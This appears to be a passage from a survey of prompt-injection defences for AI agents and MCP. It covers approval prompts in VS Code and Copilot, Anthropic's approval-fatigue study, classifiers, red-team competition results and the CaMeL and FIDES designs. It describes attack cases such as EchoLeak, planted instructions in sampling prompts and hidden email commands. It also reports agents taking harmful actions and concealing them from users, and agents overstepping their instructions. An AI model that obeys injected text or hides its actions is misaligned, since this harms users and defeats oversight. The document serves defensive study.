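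Larger surveys found many injections but few attempts to steal data. Khodayari and colleagues searched about 1.2 billion web addresses, mainly from an October 2025 crawl, and found 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. Of these injections, 87% were invisible to people. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or a system's instructions. More than half were meant to disrupt AI systems, usually by making them produce nonsense, and thousands came from website owners who wanted to protect their content or detect bots. Similarly, a teacher could use Howard's sixth problem to catch students using AI.

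Google searched a similar archive and reported in April 2026 that malicious injections had risen by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it gave no absolute number. Most of the attempts were simple, and Google saw little sign that attackers were using the more advanced methods researchers had published.

Both surveys searched public pages for known wording, so they would miss unusual phrasing and pages that show hostile text only to AI agents. They also could not examine private mailboxes, where an attack like EchoLeak would arrive.

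## Approval prompts and logs in the host application

The EchoLeak attack needed no one's approval, so the employee had no chance to refuse it. With sampling, the host can easily ask the user for approval before the model runs, because the server's prompt must first pass through the client. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol still only recommends a review at that point, so the user's protection depends on what each host's developers built.

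### Sampling in Visual Studio Code

Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, added support for sampling in June 2025. Kirschner, Peet and Leonhardt (2025), in *The Complete MCP Experience*, called it perhaps the most upvoted MCP capability. When a server made its first sampling request, the editor asked the user to confirm, according to VS Code's *May 2025 (version 1.101)* (2025). The user could also use the list of servers to choose which models a server was allowed to use and to open a log of its requests.

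By November 2026, the controls depended on the agent's harness, the software that sends text to the model and carries out its tool calls. VS Code's *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot* covers the current Copilot harness and an older Local harness, due for removal in February 2027.

| | Local harness | Copilot harness |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The user authorises a server to access models | The user approves sampling per server, and it works only while the agent is handling a message |
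| Choice of models | The user can restrict each server to certain models | The Local restrictions do not apply, and the server's preferences are only hints |
| Past requests | "Show Sampling Requests" opens a log | No log described |

The setting that lists the models available for sampling is empty by default, according to VS Code's *AI settings reference*. Restricting a server to a cheap model limits the cost of each request but not the number of requests.

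VS Code's documentation does not specify how long a sampling permission lasts. The 2025 release asked the user only at the first request, so the answer must have covered later requests too. The rules for other actions are much more exact. According to VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions*, a user of the Copilot harness can allow a terminal command, a website or a file once, for the current session, or always. An "always" permission remains in effect after a restart. Permission to fetch pages from a site does not cover its subdomains, and permission to read a file does not cover editing it. Permission to use sampling does not comparably limit what the server may put in its prompts.

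VS Code also has an Autopilot mode, in which every tool runs without confirmation. Sampling in this mode still requires the user's prior approval.

### Hosts that ask about each request

Microsoft's *Getting the most out of MCP in Visual Studio* (2025) describes a dialog that shows all the details of a sampling request, which the user has to confirm before anything runs. Users can also respond in the chat window, according to Microsoft's release notes.

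Copilot CLI, the command-line version of GitHub's assistant, is also supposed to ask for approval of every request. GitHub's *Understanding MCP Servers* calls this a security boundary that stops servers from silently using up the user's AI quota. However, Copilot CLI and VS Code's Copilot harness share underlying software, and VS Code's documentation describes approving each server rather than each request. The two documents may cover different versions. If one approval now covers all of a server's later requests, GitHub's assurance holds only for the first request.

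The protocol also recommends a review of the model's answer, but none of these hosts' documentation describes one. In GitHub's sequence, the user approves the request, then Copilot generates the answer and returns it to the server.

### Three kinds of consent

A user who clicks "Allow" may be agreeing to one of three things. The first is connecting a server, which lets it run and offer its tools. The second is letting that server use the model, which allows it to send prompts at the user's expense. The third is a particular exchange, and only this approval involves looking at what the server wrote. It covers the text of one prompt and, in a host that follows the protocol's full recommendation, the model's answer.

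The table applies these to Unit 42's three demonstrations, assuming the user agrees to the connection and to the use of the model. Both would seem reasonable to someone who has just installed a code summariser and asked for a summary.

| Consent | Unwanted story | Planted instruction | Unrequested file |
|---|---|---|---|
| To connect the server | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| To let it use the model | Passes | Passes | Passes |
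| To one prompt | Visible before the model runs | Visible before the model runs | Visible before the model runs |
| To the answer | Visible, but the user has already paid | Visible before it reaches the conversation | Visible, perhaps after the tool has written the file |

VS Code's per-server approval is the second kind. It would have interrupted the malicious summariser's first request, but the user would have been deciding only whether the server could use a model, and it was sensible to approve that. Visual Studio's dialog is the third kind, at least for the prompt. It could have exposed all three attacks if "all details" includes the whole prompt and the user read past the source code to the extra instruction at the end.

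Writing the file might also have required an ordinary tool approval, if the call went through the client. That approval covers the action itself, so it can work even when nobody has read the server's prompt. It doesn't help with the story, which involved no further action.

### Permission for a server that later changes

Users give the first two kinds of consent based on how a server behaves at the time, so the silent changes the NSA warns about can undermine both. Many of these changes are harmless small improvements, which servers can receive continually in the background. If a host required approval for every update, users would see many more prompts, nearly all for legitimate changes.

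When a server announces that its list of tools has changed, Visual Studio cancels the user's earlier tool approvals, according to Microsoft's *Use MCP servers*. Microsoft added this to prevent rug pulls, but a malicious server could change a tool without announcing it. A newer check does not depend on the announcement. At startup, Visual Studio compares the server's configuration, and then a fingerprint of its tools, prompts, resources and instructions, with the last version the user trusted. If anything differs, the user has to review the change before the server may run (Microsoft, 2026). This is close to the pinning that Invariant Labs recommended.

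The fingerprint check would be less useful against a server that misuses sampling. The "prompts" in the fingerprint are templates that a server publishes for users to pick from, whereas the server writes a sampling prompt during a tool call. Unit 42's summariser could send harmless prompts for a month and then start adding a request for a story, without changing its tool description or fingerprint. If the host asks for permission only once per server, the original permission would cover the new prompts.

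### Do people read approval prompts?

For a long time, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asked users for approval by default before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic sees the high rate as a sign that many people click through by reflex.

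An approval rate alone does not measure how well users notice danger. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a careful user who refused only that one would approve 99.9%, a higher rate than that of real users. Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented to them, but only 3% of permission prompts, so people evidently do engage with some dialogs. But users can reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so the gap does not show how well they notice danger either.

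In a controlled study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

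Testers refused only 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic check on the agent's actions, blocked 937 of them, or 89%. It allowed only six of the commands that testers refused. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention after many requests. The evidence is not conclusive, because Anthropic does not report whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who already clicked fastest. Fatigue also cannot be the main reason testers approved dangerous commands, since about 83% did so even when the command came early.

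The testers had less at stake than developers working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, but knowing about the evaluation could have made them more careful. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product, and announced in the same article that auto mode would become the default. An independent replication with people working on their own code would be stronger evidence.

Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules, such as one allowing any Python program, allowed almost anything in practice. About 62% of users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed.

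Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the controlled study because a model graded the harm, and because auto mode was not yet the default, so the people who used it may have had different habits or tasks.

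### The NSA's guidance and the case for logs

The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center released guidance on MCP on 20 May (NSA, 2026). One of its main concerns is poor approval workflows. Many programs ask users both to grant account access and to confirm individual actions, but others have no way to add such approvals.

None of the nine headings in the NSA's recommendations is about approval prompts, and most of the measures would work whether or not a user was paying attention. The NSA wants organisations to run tools in sandboxes, deny servers access to files and networks they do not need, and treat every tool's output as untrusted before passing it to the next tool. It also recommends keeping an inventory of all servers, with their versions and known weaknesses, and regularly scanning the network for unauthorised servers.

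The agency found that many programs log little or nothing. It recommends logging every tool call and model call, with the exact inputs, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. Security teams could then connect these logs to their existing monitoring software and look for unexpected tool calls or unusual patterns of messages.

If the client in Unit 42's demonstrations had logged the exact input to each model call, the log would have included the server's extra instructions, and an investigator could have traced the pirate speech to its source. The host would have to store the full text, because nobody can read an injected sentence from a hash. That text may include private code or email, so the log would also need protection.

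Logs also come too late to prevent the first harm. They are better suited to detecting repeated behavior, such as a server adding an unwanted story to every summary, provided a person or program checks them. VS Code's documented sampling log belongs to the Local harness, so users will lose it in February 2027 unless the Copilot harness gets one.

### When to ask the user

GitHub describes approval as a security boundary, taking one side in a dispute about human review. Those on this side consider review the main safeguard because it leaves decisions about data and money to the person affected by them. The maintainers of MCP's software development kit took a similar position when they rejected the report about changed tool descriptions.

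Anthropic, by contrast, argues that asking users to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day puts too much of the burden on them, and that software should handle the routine ones. It still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems. In its earlier article, Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who approves every action carefully, since the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions.

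VS Code offers a similar compromise called Assisted permissions, in which a model judges each tool call and the user sees only the ones it does not approve. VS Code warns that the model can make mistakes and does not replace the user's judgement. Both companies thus keep human review, and the remaining dispute is mostly about which actions should require a prompt.

The evidence supports asking users for approval less often, but gives little reason to expect that this alone will work well. Testers caught about three times as many dangerous commands early in a session as after 50 prompts, but even early on they missed five out of six. The content of the prompt matters too, as the half-hidden message in the WhatsApp demonstration showed.

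The evidence for sampling is indirect, because Anthropic tested shell commands, not prompts written by servers. Shell commands are usually short, and an extra sentence below several hundred lines of source code would probably be harder to spot. If a host asked for approval of every sampling request, users would likely click many times but rarely refuse a harmful request. Asking only once per server would reduce the clicking, but users would not check the text of each request.

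A host could combine one approval per server with fixed limits on tokens and requests, and interrupt the user again only when the agent is about to write a file, send data or exceed a spending limit. With Unit 42's server, the limits would cap the tokens used for the story, and writing the file would trigger a prompt if the tool call went through the client. The planted instruction would still take effect, because it changed only how the agent wrote, and no host requires the user's approval for that.

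## Models and filters trained to resist injection

In Anthropic's study, testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown, and some injections never trigger an approval prompt. Developers therefore also use two defences that don't rely on the user. They train the model to give some sources of text more authority than others, and they add a classifier, a separate program that scores incoming text or proposed actions for signs of an attack. Neither defence changes the agent's design, so the model still reads strangers' text alongside the user's request and can still call the same tools.

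### Training a model to rank instructions

Developers use examples to teach a model how to rank instructions. They build conversations in which a low-ranked message contradicts a higher-ranked one, such as a web page that tells an agent to forward the user's email when the user asked only for a summary. Training rewards the response the model would have given if the page had not contained that instruction. Other examples must reward the model for using low-ranked text, because an agent that ignored every instruction in a tool result could not follow an installation guide, even if the user had asked it to.

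TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that OpenAI tests this training with direct and indirect attacks. In results from August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of the direct attacks and 3.77% of the indirect ones.

Part of that gap may come from the attacks, since OpenAI used different ones for each test. But indirect injection is also harder to solve with a ranking. When a user contradicts the system message, the model only has to follow the higher-ranked instruction. A tool result, however, often doesn't conflict with any instruction. For example, an agent asked to handle an invoice needs the bank account named in it, but the agent can't use the ranking to determine whether that account belongs to a thief.

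Ranking by source helps even less with sampling, where the server's prompt has the user role.

### Screening text and actions

A classifier usually produces a score, and the developer chooses the threshold at which the host blocks an item. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but raises the false-positive rate, the share of harmless items that the classifier wrongly flags. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) gives the example of MINDGUARD, which looks for attacks in a model's internal activity. At one threshold, MINDGUARD caught 91.2% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.9%, but at another its false-positive rate was 38.9%.

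False alarms also stop agents from finishing their work. In another system that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reviewed, the full set of defences wrongly flagged 21.6% of harmless requests, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 93.5% to 78.4%.

The host can run a classifier on text before the model reads it, as Unit 42 recommended for sampling prompts. This can stop an injection before it has any effect, but only if the classifier recognises the attack from its wording. Microsoft 365 Copilot had a classifier for this purpose, but the EchoLeak email got past it, according to Reddy and Gujral.

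Alternatively, the host can check each action before the agent carries it out, as Anthropic's auto mode does. The wording of the injection then matters less, because sending a private file to a stranger looks suspicious whatever caused it. This check works poorly when the harmful action resembles the user's task, and Dziemian and colleagues deliberately chose such actions for their competition. An agent sorting email has good reasons to mark messages as read, so a classifier would have to work out that a particular message was important. A check on actions would also miss Unit 42's unwanted story.

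### A competition that required concealment

The competition is a harder test of a model than a fixed list of attacks, because people change their approach when an attack fails. The security company Gray Swan ran it over three weeks with AI developers and government institutes, and offered $40,000 in prizes. The platform hid the models' names so that reputation would not influence which ones the 464 participants attacked.

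Besides the program that checked for the harmful action, a second judge scored the agent's reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, which always included concealment. The reply had to score above 7 on each, a threshold the organisers based on earlier competitions and did not tune on the new data. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both checks, seven used only the program and two used only the judge.

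Attackers' success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates were 1.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.8% against Kimi K2. Attackers succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Because of the concealment rule, these rates understate how often the agents did something harmful. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the concealment check in about 53% of those cases, which gives the reported 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, the reply passed in 23.7% of cases, so its reported rate of 0.5% implies harmful actions in roughly 2% of attempts. A clue in the reply might let the user restore a deleted file from a backup, but it comes too late to protect stolen data.

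Training seems to matter more than general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, yet attackers succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. Across all the models, GPQA score correlated only weakly with attack success rate (−0.31), and the correlation could easily be due to chance. But Meta trained SecAlign-70B specifically to resist injection, and attackers still succeeded against it more often than against the Claude and GPT models.

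### Old attacks and new attackers

Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 successful attacks against every model, plus two that had not taken part. Only 2.5% of these attacks worked on Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Slightly fewer worked on Kimi K2 with step-by-step reasoning (30%) than without it (35%). Wang and colleagues found the reverse for poisoned tool descriptions on the Qwen3 models, so reasoning does not consistently help or harm.

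Whether an attack worked on other models depended heavily on which model it had originally beaten. The rerun included 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, and they succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A developer who tested a strong model only with attacks collected from weaker ones could therefore get an excellent result even if the model were vulnerable to attacks designed for it.

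Defences that do well on fixed tests have failed for a similar reason. Dziemian and colleagues cite an October 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers who adapted got past defences whose reported attack success rates were 0%.

Human attackers may not be the strongest either. OpenAI trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and tested it against GPT-5.1 in an internal copy of the competition, using scenarios that were not part of GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people. The comparison probably overstates GPT-Red's advantage somewhat, because GPT-5.1 joined the competition late and received fewer human attempts than the other models, while a program can keep trying for as long as its operator pays for it.

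The result still weakens the idea that the competition's rates are an upper bound. That idea is based on how much the participants knew, not on how skilled or persistent an attacker can be.

Gray Swan has continued the competition. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the company Reflection, lists further rounds up to August 2026. It also reports a three-week public contest with large prizes for attacks on production agents, the complete software that customers use. Such a contest can test a model together with its filters and approval rules.

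### Figures from the developers

Anthropic and OpenAI publish injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany their models. The models in the table predate both Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and the GPT-6.2 models (OpenAI, *GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026).

The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat, the Fable 5 figure from Digital Applied (2026), and the Opus 5 figures from The Decoder. The GPT-6 Sol figures come from *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), which reports the share of attacks that failed. The table converts these to attack success rates.

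| Model | Test | Attempts or scenarios | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 attempts | 0% without added safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, with extended thinking | One attempt | 17.8% without added safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | Up to 200 attempts | 78.6% without added safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, with an attacker who adapts | 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
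| Claude Opus 5 | Using a browser | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general injection test | Up to 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks that GPT-Red wrote | Share of all attempts | About 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect attacks | Average across OpenAI's tests | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Direct attacks | Share of attacks | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect attacks | Share of attacks | 2.87% |

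The last column can't be used to rank the models, because the rates depend on the task and the number of attempts. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 alone run from 0% to 78.6%. Even tests with similar names can differ. Opus 4.6 had a rate of 0% in coding, while Digital Applied gives 2.09% for the later Opus 4.8. The newer model may have been worse, or Anthropic may have made the test harder. Similarly, the fall from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.87% for GPT-6 Sol is an improvement of about a quarter only if OpenAI used comparable attacks both times.

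The meaning of Fable 5's 0.41% figure depends on whether it measures attempts or scenarios. If 0.41% of individual attempts succeeded, and each attempt were independent, an attacker with 200 attempts at one scenario would have about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, the model was far safer.

The Decoder reports that Opus 5 is nearly immune to injection in Anthropic's own software. Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is impressive, but it doesn't prove that the true success rate is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of similar attacks, a true rate as high as 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. The result is also weak evidence of how the same model would perform in another company's browser agent, which may lack Anthropic's safeguards.

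Gray Swan's test allows a fairer comparison because it covered several Anthropic models. With up to 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.8% against Fable 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5 and 2.0% against Opus 5. The last three are substantially better than Opus 4.8, but the differences among them may mean little. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successors to Fable and Mythos explains that those two are versions of one model with different safeguards against misuse. The safeguards mainly concern biology and cybersecurity, so the 0.2-point gap between the two could easily be chance.

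### Why a low rate can still matter

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A defence that cut the success rate per attempt from 1% to 0.1% would lower the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts from 63% to about 10%, but an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would be back at 63%. Sending another email or publishing another web page costs very little, so a tenfold improvement in the model may be only a small obstacle. The improvement helps much more when each attempt is expensive or likely to expose the attacker.

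Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be far off, as the Opus 4.6 results show. If each attempt had a 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 98% chance of succeeding within 20 attempts and would almost certainly succeed within 200. The measured success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. This is probably because some scenarios were easy to attack and others were very hard, so attackers who failed at first often kept failing.

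In the same results, the added safeguards lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts by about 21 points but left it above 50%. The rates with and without safeguards are what a test with 14 scenarios would give if attackers had succeeded in 11 without safeguards and eight with them. If the test was that small, the whole reduction came from three scenarios.

Learning from failed attempts has the opposite effect. In the competition, successful attacks on each model kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. Some discoveries also carried over to other scenarios and models. One participant's 63 nearly identical attacks together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

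Attempts against different people are also linked. If an attacker sends the same email to 100 companies that use the same assistant, all of them are safe from it when the model reliably recognises the attack, but many could lose data on the same day when it doesn't. An average success rate of 1% could mean that each email compromises about one company in 100, or that most emails fail everywhere and a few compromise many companies at once.

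### An audit of a layered filter

A filter's success rate can depend as much on the scoring as on the filter. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş showed this by auditing CASCADE, a filter they had built for MCP text. They reran it on 5,000 samples and examined each decision.

CASCADE first checks a text against a list of suspicious patterns. It then measures how close the text's meaning is to 565 reference examples, some harmless and some malicious. It uses the results to allow the text, block it or refer it to a person. In one configuration, a small language model on the user's machine reviews some of the doubtful cases before a person sees them.

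Most ways of scoring a filter allow only two outcomes, so the researchers had to decide whether a referral counted as flagging the text. Without the language model, CASCADE had a false-positive rate of 11.70% if referrals counted and 1.51% if only blocks did. The filter made the same decisions in both cases, so a developer could truthfully advertise either rate.

The lower number doesn't reflect how much human work this configuration requires. It referred 68.5% of all samples to a person, partly because most of the samples were attacks. The 23 harmless texts that CASCADE blocked were 1.51% of the harmless samples, so there were about 1,520 harmless samples and almost 3,500 attacks. These figures imply that CASCADE referred roughly 94% of the attacks to a person instead of blocking them. Its protection would then depend mostly on human judgement, which did poorly in Anthropic's study.

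In ordinary use, nearly all the text would be harmless, and CASCADE's rates imply about 15 wrongful blocks and 102 referrals for every 1,000 harmless texts. False alarms may vastly outnumber attacks. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on roughly one public web page in 100,000. At that frequency, a filter with a false-positive rate of 1.51% would wrongly block about 1,500 pages for each page that contained an injection.

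The samples also made CASCADE look better than it was. The researchers had created 65.6% of them by placing existing texts inside one of five fixed templates, and the template alone was enough to tell whether a sample was an attack. When they compared the same texts with and without templates, the templates raised the detection rate from 86.0% to 98.0% and lowered the false-positive rate from 21.2% to 3.2%. Real attackers will not use these templates, so the results without them are a better guide to how CASCADE would perform against them.

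The program also did not work as its developers had described. The threshold that was supposed to trigger blocks did so only among the first 48 samples. When the program ran without the language model, every later block came from a component meant to inspect replies from the host. The test contained no such replies, so the program gave this component a copy of the incoming text instead. All 23 wrongful blocks came from this component, so even the favorable 1.51% figure reflects its performance on text it was not meant to inspect.

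Adding the language model did not change the scores when referrals counted as flagging the text, but it turned 1,492 referrals into blocks and cut the share of samples waiting for human review from 68.5% to about 39%. These scores therefore do not reflect how the language model would affect users. It also added a delay of 2.5 seconds to each of the 32.6% of samples it reviewed.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş could find these problems because they had recorded every decision, and they have published the records and the samples. An early version of their paper presented the pattern-matching component's results as those of the whole system. They also reviewed six other defences for MCP and found a usable false-positive rate for only three, each measured under different conditions.

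## CaMeL and the separation of instructions from data

Training and filters make injections less likely to work, but the model that reads the attacker's text still decides what the agent does next. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, uses one model to read the text and another to decide what the agent does. Fooling the model that reads the text does not by itself give an attacker control of the agent's tools.

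Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL builds on a two-model pattern that Willison outlined in 2023. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison wrote that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" in two and a half years, and that this paper was an exception.

The name stands for "Capabilities for Machine Learning". Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its three parts:

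- **The privileged model** reads the user's request and writes a plan in the form of a short program. It never reads untrusted content.
- **The quarantined model** reads untrusted content, such as an email, and extracts information from it. It has no tools.
- **The interpreter** is ordinary software that runs the program and makes the tool calls. It tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call it runs a policy, a piece of code that checks the tags and allows or denies the call.

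Following data through a program by means of such tags is called information-flow tracking, and computer scientists have studied it since the 1970s.

### Sending Bob his document

Suppose a user types "send the document Bob asked for to the address in his message".

1. The privileged model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a program that gets Bob's message, extracts a document name and an email address, fetches the document and sends it to the address.
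2. The interpreter runs the program and fetches Bob's message.
3. The quarantined model reads the message and returns the name and the address. The interpreter tags both as coming from the message.
4. The interpreter fetches the document and tags it with the people who may read it.
5. The interpreter checks the policy and, if the policy allows the call, sends the email.

Now suppose an attacker has taken over Bob's account and planted an instruction in the message.

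| What the attacker wants | What happens under CaMeL |
|---|---|
| The agent searches the mailbox for passwords | Nothing, because the plan has no such step |
| The agent deletes the user's files | Nothing, for the same reason |
| The document goes to the attacker's address | The quarantined model may return that address, and only the policy can stop the email |
| The agent sends a more sensitive document | The quarantined model may return the wrong name, and again only the policy can stop the email |

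The outcome therefore depends largely on the policy. One reasonable policy would let the agent email a document only to people who may already read it. This would block the attacker's address and allow Bob's if Bob already had access. A stricter policy, requiring the address to come from the user, would block the attack but also the legitimate request, since the user told the agent to take the address from the message. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a very similar plan, in which the agent finds Bob's address in a chat channel and messages him. Their strict policy rejects the plan even when there is no attack.

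### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL's main guarantee is control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a guarantee that the agent can only follow a plan determined by the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data can affect which of the planned branches the agent takes, but cannot add a new one. The policies also guarantee that every tool call complies with the developer's rules for its inputs.

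Neither guarantee ensures that the content is true. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an email that makes the quarantined model produce an empty summary. The agent then sends that summary to the right person, and every step complies with the plan.

The tool descriptions must be trustworthy, because the privileged model reads them. An attacker who can write one, as in the WhatsApp demonstration, can influence the plan.

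A developer can also pass blocked calls to the user for approval, but this gives little protection if the user approves everything.

CaMeL requires the agent's plan to be fixed in advance, but some requests produce a plan so general that an attacker can still choose the agent's actions. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, tested CaMeL on a task that asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With policies switched off, the privileged model wrote a loop that could carry out whichever tool calls the file specified, including any written by an attacker who controlled the file.

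The guarantees also depend on the interpreter tracking data correctly. Garby and colleagues found several leaks. For example, when a program changes a variable only if a secret condition is true, CaMeL tags the variable as secret if the change happens but not if the program skips it. The unchanged variable can then reveal the secret. They also found that inserting an untrusted value into text could make the value count as trusted. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python, the language of the plans, because some of its features make information flow hard to analyse.

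### Tests on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in four settings: an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and the messaging app Slack. *AgentDojo* (2024), the paper that introduced it, describes 97 user tasks and 629 security tests. Each security test combines a user task with an attacker's goal, and software checks whether the agent achieved either one. The paper describes its attacks as relatively simple.

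*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL originally eliminated nearly all attacks while maintaining comparable task performance. Later tests with newer models support the claim about attacks but show a larger drop in completed tasks.

Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and ran 949 attacks per model. They used CaMeL without policies, so the table shows the effect of separating the two models.

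| Model | Attack success rate, undefended | Attack success rate, CaMeL in every agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL nearly eliminated successful attacks on the two most vulnerable models but had little room to improve the newest ones. It could still help protect those newer models, because the test used attacks fixed in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's perfect score may not hold against attackers who adapt their methods.

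On AssetOpsBench, a separate benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Performance drops partly because the privileged model has to write code to handle tool results it never receives. The researchers had to add a description of each tool's output format before CaMeL worked reasonably well.

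Policies cost more tasks. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with policies off and on.

| Model | Tasks completed, policies off | Tasks completed, policies on | Successful attacks, policies off | Successful attacks, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 1 of 240 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 4 of 382 | 0 of 357 |

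Nikolaou and colleagues got a similar result when they ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on all 97 tasks, without attacks. CaMeL completed 49, failed 22 because the plan did not do what the user wanted, and blocked 26 for breaking a policy.

In the banking tests, the policies stopped the remaining 0.8% of attacks but also blocked nearly half of the tasks that CaMeL could otherwise complete. The benchmark probably understates how much protection the policies add. About two-thirds of its combinations of task and attack required a tool call or file that the plan would never include, so separating the models was generally enough. An attacker who knew about CaMeL would focus on the values the plan does use, such as the address in Bob's message, where policies are the only protection.

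### Microsoft's FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft designed FIDES, which also tracks information flow and checks a policy before each tool call. FIDES labels data by whether the data is trusted and who may read it. Anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted, and anything derived from two documents is restricted to people who may read both. If Alice, Ben and Carol may read one document and Ben, Carol and Dan may read another, only Ben and Carol may receive a summary of both.

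FIDES differs from CaMeL mainly in planning one step at a time. It keeps untrusted results out of the planning model's context by storing them in variables, which the model can pass to tools without reading. If the planning model needs to know something before it can continue, it can ask a quarantined model a question with a restricted answer. For example, it can ask whether an email contains a meeting request and allow only yes or no. An attacker can make that answer wrong but can't use it to pass an instruction to the planning model.

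The planning model can also read a variable in full. Its context then counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential actions from that point on.

In the AgentDojo test, FIDES stopped every real injection with its policies on, while 21 succeeded with them off and 152 succeeded against an ordinary agent. The table gives the share of tasks completed with GPT-4o when nobody was attacking.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with labels and policies | FIDES with policies |
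|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than the ordinary agent under the same policies. But its completion rate was about 34 percentage points lower than that of the undefended agent a developer might be using. A better model reduced the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

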